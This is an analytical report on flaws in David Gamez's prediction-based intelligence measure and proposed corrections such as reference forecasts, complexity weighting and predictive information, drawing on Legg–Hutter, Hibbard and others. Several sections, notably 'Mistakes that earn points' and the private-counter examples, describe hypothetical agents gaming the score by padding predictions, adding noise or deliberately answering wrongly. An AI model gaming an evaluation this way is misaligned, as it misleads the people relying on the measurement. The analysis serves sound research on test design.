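If the random distribution that Gamez subtracts is an even guess between "wall" and "no wall", each prediction that a wall will stay scores 0.541 points instead of 1, and the wall agent's 1,000 predictions total 541. If each person in the crowd could go in any of eight directions, the crowd agent's 10 predictions total about 7 points, so the wall agent still scores more than 70 times as much after the subtraction.

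Meteorologists have stronger reference forecasts than chance. Murphy lists chance alongside climatology (the long-run frequencies) and persistence (the forecast that nothing will change). H. H. Clayton argued for using the long-run frequencies as the reference in 1889. He thought everyone ought to know the climate where they live, so a forecast has value only if it does better than stating well-known facts about that climate. CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is very accurate and nearly useless.

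The table shows the prediction match remaining after subtracting each reference. The agent predicts perfectly in every case. The light is on for twelve hours and off for twelve, and the counter runs from 0 to 255 and starts again.

| Prediction | Even guess | Long-run frequency | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall will stay | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the light will be on in an hour | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
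| 50/50 for a fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| The counter's next value | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1 |

No single reference removes all the trivial predictions. "No change" predicts the wall and the light well, but it predicts a coin so badly that an agent gets more than half a point per toss for saying 50/50. An examiner could subtract the score of whichever reference does best on each variable, which would leave 0 for the wall and the coin, 0.08 for the light and 0.97 for the counter.

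The examiner could then add a reference that predicts the last change will repeat, which would be almost perfectly accurate on the counter. A programmer could respond with a counter that follows a more complicated rule, and the examiner with a more sophisticated reference. Eventually the reference would learn any regular pattern from the agent's past readings, and the agent would get no credit for learning such patterns itself. The score would then measure how much better the agent predicts than one particular reference.

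Even the long-run frequency can be too strong a reference. A robot that has just been switched on has to learn from experience that walls stay put and that the Sahara is dry. Subtracting the long-run frequency gives the robot no credit for learning this, while subtracting the accuracy of an even guess gives it the same credit every time it uses the knowledge.

The examiner also has to decide which period the frequencies come from. Suppose the town where it usually rains on 5% of days gets rain on 20% of days this year, and a forecaster who expected this says 20% every day. Using the Brier score, the forecaster's skill is 0 compared with this year's frequency but 0.12 compared with the historical one. Clayton preferred the historical frequency, and Murphy agrees that using this year's frequency underestimates skill, because the forecaster gets no credit for recognising that the year would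 be unusual.

Finally, subtracting a good reference doesn't correct a flawed scoring rule. Suppose a wall stands for 999 steps and collapses on the thousandth. The long-run guesser gives it a 99.9% chance of standing at each step, while the agent is always certain that it will stand. Judged against single outcomes, the guesser's prediction match is 0.978 on each of the first 999 steps and the agent's is 1. After subtraction, the agent has gained 22 points, more than the crowd agent could earn with perfect predictions, even though it has no more information than the guesser and didn't predict the collapse. The gain comes from the Hellinger distance, which rewards the agent's false certainty. With the match based on the Brier score, the agent would finish 0.001 points behind the guesser.

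### Counters keep their points

Subtracting the match of an even guess barely lowers the score of the counter in the table. The counter has 65,536 possible values, so an even guess has a match of only 0.002. A wider range makes blind guessing harder, but it doesn't make the counter any harder for its owner to predict.

Subtraction can therefore increase the share of the score that comes from private variables. The robot with 96 counters scored 96 points from them and 1.2 from its four sensors. If each counter has 256 values and each sensor has ten, subtraction leaves 93 points from the counters and 0.5 from the sensors. The sensors' share of the total falls from 1.2% to about 0.5%.

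Splitting one variable into several also still raises the score after subtraction. A perfect prediction of a distance reading from 0 to 255 scores 0.97 if the reading is one internal state, but 4.3 if each of its eight binary digits is a state. The agent that is certain of 35 when the reading is 36 scored 5 out of 8 on the digits before subtraction. It still scores 1.3 afterward, more than the 0.97 for correctly predicting the reading as a single state.

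### Scores below zero

Subtracting a reference score can give an agent a negative score. Gamez worries that negative intelligence might not make sense and leaves open how to handle such scores.

A negative score means that the reference guesser would have done better, but the predictor may still have useful information. The overconfident barometer reader, who says 80% when the chance of rain is 41%, has a skill of about −0.02 compared with always saying 5%, yet can tell wet days from dry ones. If an agent is always wrong about whether a light is on, reversing its answers makes them all correct. Doolittle's first score, from 1885, gave full marks to a forecaster who was always wrong because it squared the difference from chance.

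Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, argue that negative intelligence makes sense when environments can punish as well as reward. They extend Legg and Hutter's measure to rewards between −1 and 1, and give each agent a dual that behaves as the agent would if it confused rewards with punishments, so it seeks punishments as skillfully as the original seeks rewards. They prove that the dual's score is the negative of the original's, provided that the programming language used to measure complexity can describe each environment as briefly as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. They also show how to construct such a language.

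An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0. An agent that acts at random therefore scores 0, and so does a brilliant forecaster that ignores rewards. The dual and the forecaster both show that these scores measure performance, and that an agent can perform badly without being stupid.

Replacing each prediction's negative score with 0 brings back the reward for guessing. Suppose an agent picks one of four values at random and declares it certain. A quarter of the time it is right and scores 0.707 after subtraction. The rest of the time it should score −0.293, but the examiner records 0. Over 1,000 predictions it scores about 177 points in total. An agent that knows a little and has a match of 0.4 every time scores 107. If the examiner keeps the negative scores, the guesser ends up with about −43 and the better-informed agent still has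 107.

Raising a negative final total to 0 does less harm than raising the negative score for each wrong answer to 0, because most of the luck cancels out in the total. On the 100-question exam, a pure guesser would average 25 marks if the examiner ignored the penalty for each wrong answer, but only about 2.3 if the examiner raised negative totals to 0. Raising the total still hides the difference between an agent that knows nothing and one that is confidently mistaken.

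Keeping negative scores also changes how many predictions an agent should make. Alexander and Hutter remark that a player should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that pays between −1 and 0. Gamez's original sum is like the first machine, because another prediction can never lower the score. After subtraction, an agent that wants a high score should predict only where it expects to beat the reference. This is better than encouraging endless guessing, but the agent can still choose easy questions.

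Division can make negative scores extreme. If the reference has a match of 0.978, as the long-run guesser did for the wall, a complete miss has a skill score of about −44. If an examiner averaged the skill scores of individual predictions, one complete miss would cancel about 44 perfect predictions.

### Making chance zero from the start

An examiner can design the test so that random behaviour earns nothing on average, instead of correcting scores afterwards. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) does this for a test based on rewards. If all rewards are positive, even a random agent accumulates more of them the longer the test lasts. The test therefore allows rewards between −1 and 1 and uses balanced environments, in which a random agent's expected total reward is 0. It then averages the rewards over the number of turns.

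In one example, a robot sees three cells, one with a white ball, one with a black ball and one empty, and presses one of three buttons. It gets +1 for pressing the button that matches the white ball, −1 for the black ball and 0 for the empty cell. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. A robot that presses buttons at random averages 0, so the environment is balanced.

But the white ball is in the first cell in two of the four arrangements, and the black ball is never there. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages +0.5 without looking at the balls, which is half the maximum, since a robot that looks can get +1 every time. The other two buttons average −0.25 each, so pressing buttons at random averages zero and the environment is balanced. A simple strategy can still score above zero when random behaviour scores zero, just as Finley's critics could beat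 him by saying "no tornado" every time.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also exclude environments in which nothing the agent does can affect its reward, because these can't distinguish good agents from bad ones. A prediction test could similarly leave out variables that every agent predicts equally well. This would remove most walls from the test, but the examiner would first have to know how well a range of agents predicts each variable, and the agents would need to share those variables.

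### Dividing by a random search

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare organisms with chance by division instead of subtraction. They measure how efficiently an organism solves a problem:

K = log₁₀ (cost of a blind search / cost of the organism's search)

An organism that does no better than blind search gets 0, and each additional point means that it is ten times more efficient. (This K is a different quantity from Kolmogorov complexity, which is also written K.)

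The first example is an amoeba that follows a chemical trail to food ten cell lengths away. The trip takes about 100 seconds. Wandering at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, based on measurements of how such cells move, so K is about 2.2. A different formula for the random walk would lower K by only 0.3.

The second example is a flatworm that loses its head in a solution of barium chloride and grows a new one that tolerates the chemical. This takes 37 days. For the blind search, Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose the worm must find the right ten genes among 2,700 whose activity changes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, so K is about 21.

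They call this a conservative estimate, but it depends almost entirely on the number ten, which they assumed rather than measured. If the worm needed only five particular genes, K would be about 8.6, and the estimated efficiency would fall by a factor of more than a trillion. The blind search also gets no feedback when it has some of the genes right, which makes it a very weak baseline. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the random search they compare the organism with. The amoeba's score is more trustworthy because its random search is based on measured movements.

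A ratio also gives private counters more credit than subtraction does. After subtraction, a perfect prediction of a counter scores at most 1 point, however wide the counter's range. If we instead take the logarithm of the number of possible values, a counter with 256 values scores 2.4 points, slightly more than the amoeba. A counter with 70 binary digits scores 21, the same as the flatworm, and a programmer can add as many digits as the memory will hold.

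## What does weighting by complexity fix?

Subtracting chance-level accuracy leaves a private counter with nearly all its points, because its next value is hard to guess but easy for its owner to know. Gamez has another correction, which he built into his formula from the start. He multiplies the total match by the compression ratio of the agent's predictions:

PIₑ = (K/L) · PMₑ

PMₑ is the sum of the agent's matches in environment e. L is the uncompressed length of all its predictions, and K is their compressed length, which approximates their Kolmogorov complexity. If compression shrinks the predictions to a tenth of their length, the agent keeps a tenth of its points.

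### Repetition stops paying

Gamez doesn't work out what this ratio does to the sum, but the calculation is short. Suppose every prediction takes up c bits and the examiner compresses all N predictions together. Then L is cN, and the sum of the matches is N times the mean match m. The score is

(K / cN) · N · m = K · m / c

Weighting by complexity prevents an agent from raising its score much by repeating the same prediction. If an agent predicts a wall a thousand times and then a thousand times more, the second thousand predictions add almost nothing to K, because a compressor only has to change the number of repeats.

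The ratio also removes a fault of simple averaging, which penalizes an agent for attempting hard predictions. A hard prediction may lower the mean match, but it adds to K, so leaving it out no longer helps. The ratio also gives little credit for one kind of guessing. An agent that predicts 50/50 for every toss of a fair coin makes the same prediction each time, so a thousand perfectly matched predictions compress to almost nothing.

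Easy predictions still raise the mean match, however. The robot with four sensors has a mean match of 0.3, so its matches add up to 1,200 over 1,000 steps. If each prediction takes 100 bits, its 4,000 predictions take 400,000 bits. If these compress to 200,000 bits, the ratio is 0.5 and the robot scores 0.5 × 1,200 = 600. Adding 96 counters brings the total to 100,000 predictions and 10 million bits. A short program can print all the predictions about the counters, so K stays at about 200,000 bits and the ratio falls to 0.02. But the matches now add up to 97,200, so the score rises to 1,944. The counters multiply the score by about 3.2, compared with 81 for the raw sum.

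This kind of gain is limited because the mean match can't exceed 1, so poor predictors can gain the most. Suppose a second robot has the same K but predicts its sensors with a mean match of 0.9. Without counters, it scores 1,800, three times as much as the first robot. With 96 counters each, the second robot scores 1,992 and the first scores 1,944. The counters almost eliminate the effect of predictive skill on the scores, which then depend mainly on how hard the predictions are to compress.

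The ratio also doesn't stop an agent from scoring higher when an observer splits its variables. If the eight binary digits of a distance reading together take up the same space as the whole reading, K and L don't change, so a perfect prediction still scores eight times as much when each digit counts as a separate internal state.

### Adding up environments

Gamez has a second factor for totals from several environments, because otherwise an agent could double its intelligence by visiting two mazes that are almost identical. He multiplies the total by

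K(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / [K(L₁) + K(L₂) + … + K(Lₙ)]

Each L is now a string describing an environment, and K(L) is the complexity of that string. The numerator is the complexity of all the descriptions taken together. Two identical mazes take hardly more space to describe than one, so the factor is about 1/2. For ten identical mazes, it is about 1/10. If the environments have nothing in common, it is close to 1.

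This cancels the credit for duplicate environments but not for duplicate predictions, because the factor depends on how the environments differ, not on what the agent predicts in them. A street and a forest have very different descriptions, so a robot that predicts the same counters in both gets credit twice. In a hundred different environments it gets credit a hundred times, as Gamez feared. An examiner could avoid this by compressing the predictions from all the environments together. The counters would then add to K only once, although they would still raise the mean match.

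Using one factor for the whole list also means that an agent's score can rise when the examiner adds an environment where the agent fails. Suppose an agent scores 10 in each of two identical mazes, and a maze takes 1,000 bits to describe. The factor is 1,000/2,000, which reduces the agent's total from 20 to 10. If the examiner then adds a city that takes 8,000 bits to describe, and the agent scores nothing there, the factor rises to 9,000/10,000 and the total to 18. The total nearly doubles because the duplicate maze now makes up a tenth of the summed description lengths instead of half.

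Calculating the second factor also requires a description of each environment. Gamez thinks no single description of a room is fair to a robot, a dog and a human, but whoever calculates the factor still has to choose one or write a different description for each agent.

Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, compare tests instead of descriptions of environments. To find how different two tests are, they train a system on mixtures of the two in varying proportions. If the system's accuracy on the mixtures follows a straight line between its accuracies on the separate tests, the tests count as similar. The area between the line and the results measures their dissimilarity. A set of handwritten digits had a dissimilarity of 0.00017 from itself, due to chance variation in training. Its dissimilarity from a set of small photographs was 0.018, about a hundred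 times as much, but Pereyda and Holder still consider the two sets very close.

Each test then becomes a point in a space. Its distance from the origin is the test's complexity, and its distance from other points is its dissimilarity from other tests. An agent's accuracy on each test, from 0 to 1, scales that point's distance from the origin. The agent's score is the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains the origin and all the points. A copy of a test lies at the same point as the original, so it adds no volume. A test about counters alone is the same test in a street and in a forest, so it should count once.

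But combining results as a volume can heavily penalize failure on a single test. If three tests lie in independent directions, the volume depends on the product of the three distances, so an agent that does brilliantly on two tests and scores zero on the third has a volume of zero. The distances also depend on the systems that Pereyda and Holder train to measure them, a limitation they acknowledge.

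### Noise counts as complexity

A deeper problem is that random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity. If examiners give more weight to predictions that are harder to compress, they give the most weight to noise.

The agent writes its own predictions, so it can raise its score by adding random ones. Suppose the agent that predicts a wall 1,000 times has a match of 1, and its predictions compress from 100,000 bits to 120. Its score is 1.2. It then adds 1,000 predictions made of random digits, all completely wrong. The mean match falls to 0.5, but K rises to about 100,120 bits and the score rises to about 500. The random predictions raise the compression ratio, which restores the credit for the wall.

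An examiner can prevent this by calculating a separate ratio for each variable. The random predictions then score nothing because they never match, and the predictions about the wall score almost nothing because their ratio is close to zero. But an agent can still add noise to an accurate prediction. For each toss of a fair coin, it can predict a random probability between 49% and 51% instead of 50%. Its match never falls below 0.99. If it states its probabilities to six decimal places, about 14 of the 20 bits in each are random, so the ratio is about 0.72. Over a thousand tosses it scores more than 700 points, while an agent that always predicts 50% scores almost nothing.

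The examiner could instead weight predictions by the complexity of what happened, which the agent can't so easily alter. But then a sensor that picks up only static would have the highest possible weight, and an agent would get full marks for predicting it as 50/50.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2008) explain the problem in *Predictability, complexity and learning*. A random string needs a long description, but the process that produced it may be fully described in a few words, such as "toss a fair coin". At least three things can be complex: the record of what happens, the predictions of a well-informed agent, and the rule behind them. The table compares them for four examples.

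| | Record | Best predictions | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall that stays put | Simple | Simple | Simple |
| A fair coin | Complex | Simple | Simple |
| The digits of pi | Simple, but looks complex | Simple, but look complex | Simple |
| A telephone directory | Complex | Complex | Complex |

The complexity of the rule is the most promising of the three, because it gives little weight to both the wall and the coin. Legg and Hutter use something close to it. Their K(μ) is the length of a program that gives the probabilities in an environment, so a coin-tossing environment is simple even though its results are not. But the last two rows show that complexity is a poor guide to difficulty. Recognising a series of digits as part of pi can take a lot of insight even though the rule is short, while a telephone directory can be memorised without any insight, and no rule shorter than the directory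 will reproduce it.

Legg and Hutter describe their own example of a very complicated environment that is not difficult. It gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing is a perfect strategy, even though the agent may be unable to predict anything it sees. They suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex.

Pereyda and Holder measure a test's complexity roughly as follows. They train many neural networks of different sizes on the test, find the smallest one that reaches each level of accuracy, and add up these sizes. This measure handles repetition well. When they added copies of the same images to a set of handwritten digits, the set's entropy rose in proportion to the number of copies, but their measure stayed constant. When they strengthened gravity in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the task became harder and their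 measure rose, but the entropy of the observations fell.

The measure still rose when Pereyda and Holder added random noise to the digits, because networks had to be larger to reach the same accuracy. This is reasonable up to a point, since a smudged digit is harder to read. But if the noise hid the digits completely, no network of any size would beat guessing, and a high value for complexity would be misleading. In theory the measure should then fall, because there would be few levels of accuracy left to reach, but the experiment showed only a rise.

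### Should simple environments count for more?

Gamez gives more credit for complex predictions, whereas Legg and Hutter give less weight to complex environments, halving it for each extra bit of complexity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure depends almost entirely on its performance in the rest.

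In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) objects that lucky choices in simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones. Suppose a lucky guess earns an agent a reward of 0.01 in a 10-bit environment. With a weight of 1/1,024, this adds about 0.00001 to its score, while a perfect performance in a 20-bit environment adds about 0.000001. The effect is strongest if early rewards count most, since an agent makes its first choices before it has had time to learn.

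Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, but Hibbard replies that this confuses questions with answers. Shorter programs are better when an agent is looking for one that explains its observations, because the program is the agent's answer. But an examiner uses programs as questions, to generate test environments, and longer programs usually make harder tests, which suggests giving them more weight.

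But the weights can't keep increasing with program length. There are infinitely many programs, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero for their total to be finite. Hibbard therefore considers a finite collection of environments, where an examiner can give the complicated ones more weight.

Giving every environment in such a collection the same weight doesn't work either. Hibbard proves that if environments never return to an earlier state, and all those of the same size have equal weight, every agent gets the same score. For each environment that gives a reward for some action, there is another that is identical up to that moment and gives none. The agent can't tell which of the two it is in and can't try again in the same state, so its gains and losses cancel. A useful test therefore has to favour regular environments, where the past is some guide to the future.

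As a compromise, Hibbard writes the environments in an ordinary programming language that includes arithmetic, and sets a minimum and maximum program length. The minimum keeps a few trivial environments from determining the result. Arithmetic makes the environments more like the physical world, where an agent can often predict what will happen from similar past events.

The C-test avoids the problem of infinite totals because it has a fixed set of questions. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) classes it as a complexity-based test, but one in which the agent doesn't interact with an environment. Each question gives a series to continue, and harder series carry more weight. The examiner still has to check that each hard series has a pattern, because a series of random letters would be the hardest question on the test but could be answered correctly only by luck.

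### A ladder of opponents

Hibbard's later paper, *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments*, stops adding credit from different environments and instead has the agent play a guessing game against an opponent. In each round the opponent produces a 0 or a 1, and the agent tries to produce the same digit. Both see all the earlier rounds. The agent passes if, from some round onwards, it is always right.

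In the finite version of the game, each opponent is a machine with a limited number of internal states. The agent's level is the largest number m for which it beats every opponent with up to m states. Hibbard proves that for every m, some agent can beat all the opponents up to that size, but no finite agent can beat every opponent. The winning agent in his proof lists all the possible opponents up to that size, uses the first one on the list to make its predictions, and crosses off each one whose output turns out to be wrong.

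Under this scoring, an agent can't inflate its score by passing the same easy test a thousand times. A lucky guess doesn't help if it has to be right in every later round, and private counters are irrelevant because the examiner chooses the opponents.

The drawback is that a single failure can limit an agent's score. An agent that fails against one opponent with two states stays at level 1, even if it can predict millions of more complicated ones. The game also leaves out chance, and it requires an agent to be right every time from some point onwards. Even a good weather forecaster never manages that, although Hibbard suggests that one could require a proportion of correct predictions instead. A complete test is also impractical, because the number of opponents grows so fast with the number of states. With five states there are already 10 billion possible tables of rules, though many of them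 produce the same behaviour. An examiner would have to test a sample, which could miss an opponent that the agent fails against.

### Choosing the machine

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine, the idealized computer that runs programs. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter's first paper on their measure, treats this dependence as minor because changing the machine changes each complexity by at most a constant. They therefore pick one machine and keep to it.

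A constant number of bits matters here because each bit doubles or halves a weight. A shift of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Hibbard describes a machine that runs any chosen environment, such as a game of chess, when given the one-digit program "1". Every other program must start with a long string of zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and if that string has 20 zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of less than about a millionth. Deep Blue, which scores very low on an ordinary machine, would come close to the highest possible score on this one.

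*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) goes further and concludes that the measure, which Hutter co-proposed, is "entirely subjective". The argument uses AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter designed to collect as much reward as possible across all computable environments. AIXI gets the top score if it and the measure use the same reference machine. But Leike and Hutter show that on another machine AIXI can score as close as you like to the minimum, while any program, even one that always turns left, can score as close as you like to the maximum.

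Leike and Hutter build such machines by giving a high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a fixed set of instructions, but gives no reward ever again after the first departure from them. An agent that expects this punishment won't try anything else, so it may never discover that the threat was false. They contrast this with pure prediction, where the choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes for an idealized learner. This is a point in favour of prediction, but a limit on the learner's mistakes doesn't determine how much weight an examiner should give each environment.

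Nobody would choose one of these contrived machines by accident, but excluding them requires a definition of a natural machine, and Leike and Hutter see none in sight. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentions the idea of choosing the machine with the fewest states. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "symmetric" choice that gives an agent acting at random a score of exactly 1/2, but many machines meet that condition.

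Gamez's ratio depends on the compressor in the same way. Suppose the programmer replaces the robot's 96 counters with 96 variables that run through different stretches of the binary digits of pi. Their Kolmogorov complexity is small, but an ordinary file compressor can't shorten them. If the sensor predictions also resist compression, K/L is 1 and the robot gets its full 97.2 points per step again. The examiner could use a compressor that recognises pi, but the programmer could then switch to another sequence. No compressor can detect every such sequence, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

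### No credit for the wall or the coin

A wall is too regular to be worth predicting, and a fair coin is too random. Bialek and colleagues propose a quantity that is zero for both. They call it predictive information, and it is the mutual information between the past and the future of a sequence. If S(T) is the entropy of a stretch of length T, the information that a past of length T gives about a future of length T′ is

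I = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

The wall's readings never vary, so all three entropies and the predictive information are 0. Each toss of a fair coin adds 1 bit of entropy, so for ten past tosses and ten future ones, the formula gives 10 + 10 − 20 = 0. The table also includes a lamp that has a 10% chance of changing at each step and a counter that runs through 24 values from an unknown starting point. In both of these sequences, the past gives information about the future.

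| | Entropy of 10 readings | Entropy of 20 readings | Predictive information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Lamp | 5.22 | 9.91 | 0.53 |
| Counter | 4.58 | 4.58 | 4.58 |

The counter scores highest because a single observation of it determines all its future values. Measuring all the variables jointly limits how much duplicate counters can add to the score. If 96 counters always show the same value, their joint predictive information is 4.58 bits, the same as for one counter. But if each starts from its own random value, the total is 440 bits.

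Bialek and colleagues have a stricter version that also excludes counters. They argue that only the part of predictive information that grows without limit as observations continue should count as complexity. For the lamp and the counter, predictive information soon stops growing. It keeps growing when there is always more to learn about the rule. For a coin with an unknown bias, each doubling of the number of tosses eventually adds about half a bit. For a rule with ten unknown quantities, each doubling of the observations eventually adds about five bits. The wall, the fair coin, the lamp and the counter all score zero.

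Bialek and colleagues illustrated the difference with three simulated chains of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, the force between neighbours was the same throughout. In the second, it changed at random every 400,000 magnets. The third had many such forces acting over longer distances. Entropy alone barely distinguishes the chains, because it grows steadily with length in all three. Subtracting this steady growth leaves the predictive information, which was greater in the chains with more to learn about them. It stayed constant as the first chain got longer, grew slowly in the second and grew much faster in the third.

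Predictive information describes the sequence, and an agent may fail to use any of it, so a measure of intelligence could use it only as a weight, multiplied by how well the agent predicts. Estimating the weight would take a lot of data, since a sensor with two values can produce more than a million different sequences in 20 steps. The stricter version also gives no weight to a lighthouse with a long repeating pattern, although working out the pattern takes some skill. It can still give weight to a private variable, such as a simulated coin that a programmer makes the robot toss. If the robot doesn't know the coin's bias, it can always learn more about it.

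Learning progress is a related idea that does measure the agent. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft on how to build curious machines, rewards an agent for improving its predictions. The reward is the reduction in logarithmic loss from before a model update to after it, measured on the same stretch of data. An agent that already knows the wall will stay put, or already gives a fair coin 50/50 odds, gets no reward because those predictions can't improve.

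Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. An agent that starts at 50/50 loses 1 bit per toss. Once it has learned the bias, it loses 0.47 bits on average, so its progress is 0.53 bits per toss. After that it makes no further progress, however many tosses it predicts. An agent predicting an ordinary counter can likewise make progress only until it has learned how the counter works.

Csaky proposes this as a motive for an agent, but it has obvious faults as a measure of intelligence. An expert with nothing left to learn scores zero, while a beginner scores well. An agent can also score higher by starting with a worse model. If it gives an event that is sure to happen a probability of 1/1,024 and then raises that to 1, it gains 10 bits. An agent that started at 1/2 would gain only 1 bit. An examiner could give every agent the same starting model, but that is impossible with people and animals.

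Private variables can also inflate learning progress if their rules keep changing. A programmer could give the robot a new counter every day with a different rule, and the robot would make real progress each day by working out the rule, without learning anything about its environment.

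## Do the corrections work when combined?

No single correction removes every kind of trivial prediction, so an examiner would have to use several. Gamez combines two in the 2025 version of his measure, P. P adds up the accuracy of the predictions an agent makes while interacting with its normal environment, then uses Kolmogorov complexity to adjust for the complexity of the predictions and of the environment as the agent perceives it. Gamez aims to place humans, animals and machines on a single ratio scale, where a score of 20 would mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 10.

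One objection to the 2021 formula is that it gives an agent points for the same private counter in every environment it enters. Restricting the measure to the agent's normal environment may weaken this objection, but the counter also runs in that environment, so the agent can still get points for it. Someone also has to decide which environment is normal for a program that can run on any computer.

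### One light, four agents

A small example shows how the corrections interact. A light alternates between off and on, and an agent's only sensor reads 0 when the light is off and 1 when it is on. The agent can tell these two situations apart, and in each it predicts the next 500 readings. The sum in the 2021 formula then has 1,000 matches.

The knower has worked out the pattern and predicts every reading with certainty. The coin-flipper picks 0 or 1 at random each time and predicts it with certainty. The hedger always gives each value a probability of one half. The counter-keeper does the same for the light but also keeps a private counter with 256 values and makes 1,000 perfect predictions about it.

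The figures in the table were calculated for this report from Gamez's 2021 formula and from improvements he suggested but did not include in it. They are based on the assumption that regular predictions compress to 2% of their length and random ones don't compress at all. The coin-flipper's scores are averages.

| Scoring method | Knower | Coin-flipper | Hedger | Counter-keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
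| Sum of matches | 1,000 | 500 | 459 | 1,459 |
| Sum × complexity of predictions | 20 | 500 | 9.2 | 29.2 |
| Even guess subtracted, × complexity of predictions | 10.8 | 41.2 | 0 | 19.4 |
| Random pick subtracted, × complexity of predictions | 10 | 0 | −0.8 | 19.1 |
| Even guess subtracted, × complexity of environment | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 19.4 |
| The same, without private variables | 10.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

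The 2021 formula as published (second row) gives the coin-flipper 25 times as many points as the knower. Half of the coin-flipper's predictions are wrong, but it keeps all its points because its predictions can't be compressed. The knower keeps only a fiftieth of its points.

Subtracting the match of an even guess removes most of the coin-flipper's points, but the coin-flipper still scores higher than the knower. Its match averages 0.5, compared with 0.459 for the even guess, because the Hellinger distance rewards false certainty. That small surplus at full weight adds more to the score than the knower's large surplus at a weight of 0.02.

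The knower would win if its predictions compressed to more than about 7.6% of their length. But in a long enough test they always compress below that, because a program that prints alternating digits hardly grows when it prints more of them. If each agent made 10,000 predictions instead of 1,000, the knower would still score about 10.8, while the coin-flipper's average would rise to 412.

If the examiner instead subtracts 0.5, the average match of a random pick, the coin-flipper averages 0 but can still beat the knower's 10 points by luck. It needs at least 511 correct predictions out of 1,000, which happens about a quarter of the time. If ten coin-flippers take the test, there is a 95% chance that at least one beats the knower.

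Unlike most tests, this one depends more on luck as it gets longer. With 10,000 predictions, the knower still scores 10, but the standard deviation of the coin-flipper's score grows from 16 points to 50, so the coin-flipper beats the knower about 42% of the time.

### Mistakes that earn points

An agent that knows the pattern doesn't need luck to raise its score, because it can give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose it reverses a random fifth of its predictions. Its average match falls from 1 to 0.8, but its predictions now compress to only about 72% of their length, since the compressed version has to record where the mistakes are. With the even guess subtracted, it scores

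(0.8 − 0.459) × 1,000 × 0.722 ≈ 246

This is about 23 times the score of an agent that makes no mistakes. If 0.5 is subtracted instead, it scores 217 and the agent that makes no mistakes scores 10, so choosing a different reference guesser doesn't solve the problem.

An agent's measured intelligence can also fall as it learns under the 2021 formula. Suppose an agent begins by guessing at random and gradually works out the pattern. Its score starts at 500 and rises to about 617 when 70% of its predictions are right, but then falls to 20 as the remaining mistakes disappear. Gamez defines fluid intelligence as the rate at which the score changes, so the agent's fluid intelligence is negative during this later stage of learning.

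A proper scoring rule solves only part of this problem. If the match is calculated from the Brier score, an even guess about the light has a match of 0.75. After subtraction and weighting by the complexity of the predictions, the knower scores 5, the hedger 0 and the coin-flipper −250. These three are in the right order, but an agent that is deliberately wrong a tenth of the time scores 70, which is higher than the knower.

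### Weighting by the environment instead

These faults arise because the formula multiplies the score by the complexity of something the agent produces. If the examiner compressed the light's actual readings instead, the weight would be 0.02 for every agent and so wouldn't affect their ranking. Without subtraction, the knower would score 20, the coin-flipper 10 and the hedger 9.2.

Subtracting the even guess changes these scores to 10.8, 0.8 and 0. The coin-flipper would have to get all 1,000 predictions right to equal the knower. Reversing a fifth of the predictions now lowers a knowledgeable agent's score from 10.8 to 6.8.

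The 2021 formula's own factor for the complexity of environments wouldn't help here, because it is always 1 when there is only one environment.

The 2025 measure takes account of both the predictions and the perceived environment. If it multiplies the matches by both complexities, the environment factor is the same for all agents that perceive the light the same way, and the prediction factor still puts the coin-flipper above the knower. Weighting by the environment fixes the ranking only if it replaces weighting by the predictions. The results for the plain sum apply to any measure that adds up matches without correcting them, but the exact figures for the weighted scores apply only to the 2021 formula and the changes described here.

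Weighting by the environment still gives the most weight to noise, but this does no harm after subtraction if the examiner knows the true probabilities. Suppose each agent gets a second sensor that picks up only static and has a weight of 1. The best forecast for that sensor, 50/50, scores 0 after subtraction, so it adds nothing to the agent's total despite the high weight.

If the examiner has only the actual readings, false certainty raises an agent's score again. The coin-flipper gains about 41 points from the static and finishes with 42, while the knower still has 10.8. Switching to a match based on the Brier score corrects this. The knower then scores 5, the hedger 0 and the coin-flipper −255. In this example, a proper score and weighting by the environment are enough to get the right order on both sensors. Subtracting the even guess's score lowers every agent's score by the same amount,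 so it doesn't change the order, but it stops the static from adding 750 points each to the knower and the hedger.

### The counter-keeper

Even with these changes, the counter-keeper beats the knower in every row of the table except the last, where the examiner leaves out variables that have no connection with the environment. The counter-keeper knows no more about the light than the hedger does, but its counter earns 968 points after subtraction and before weighting. The knower earns only 541 for understanding the light, because an even guess scores much better with two possible values than with 256.

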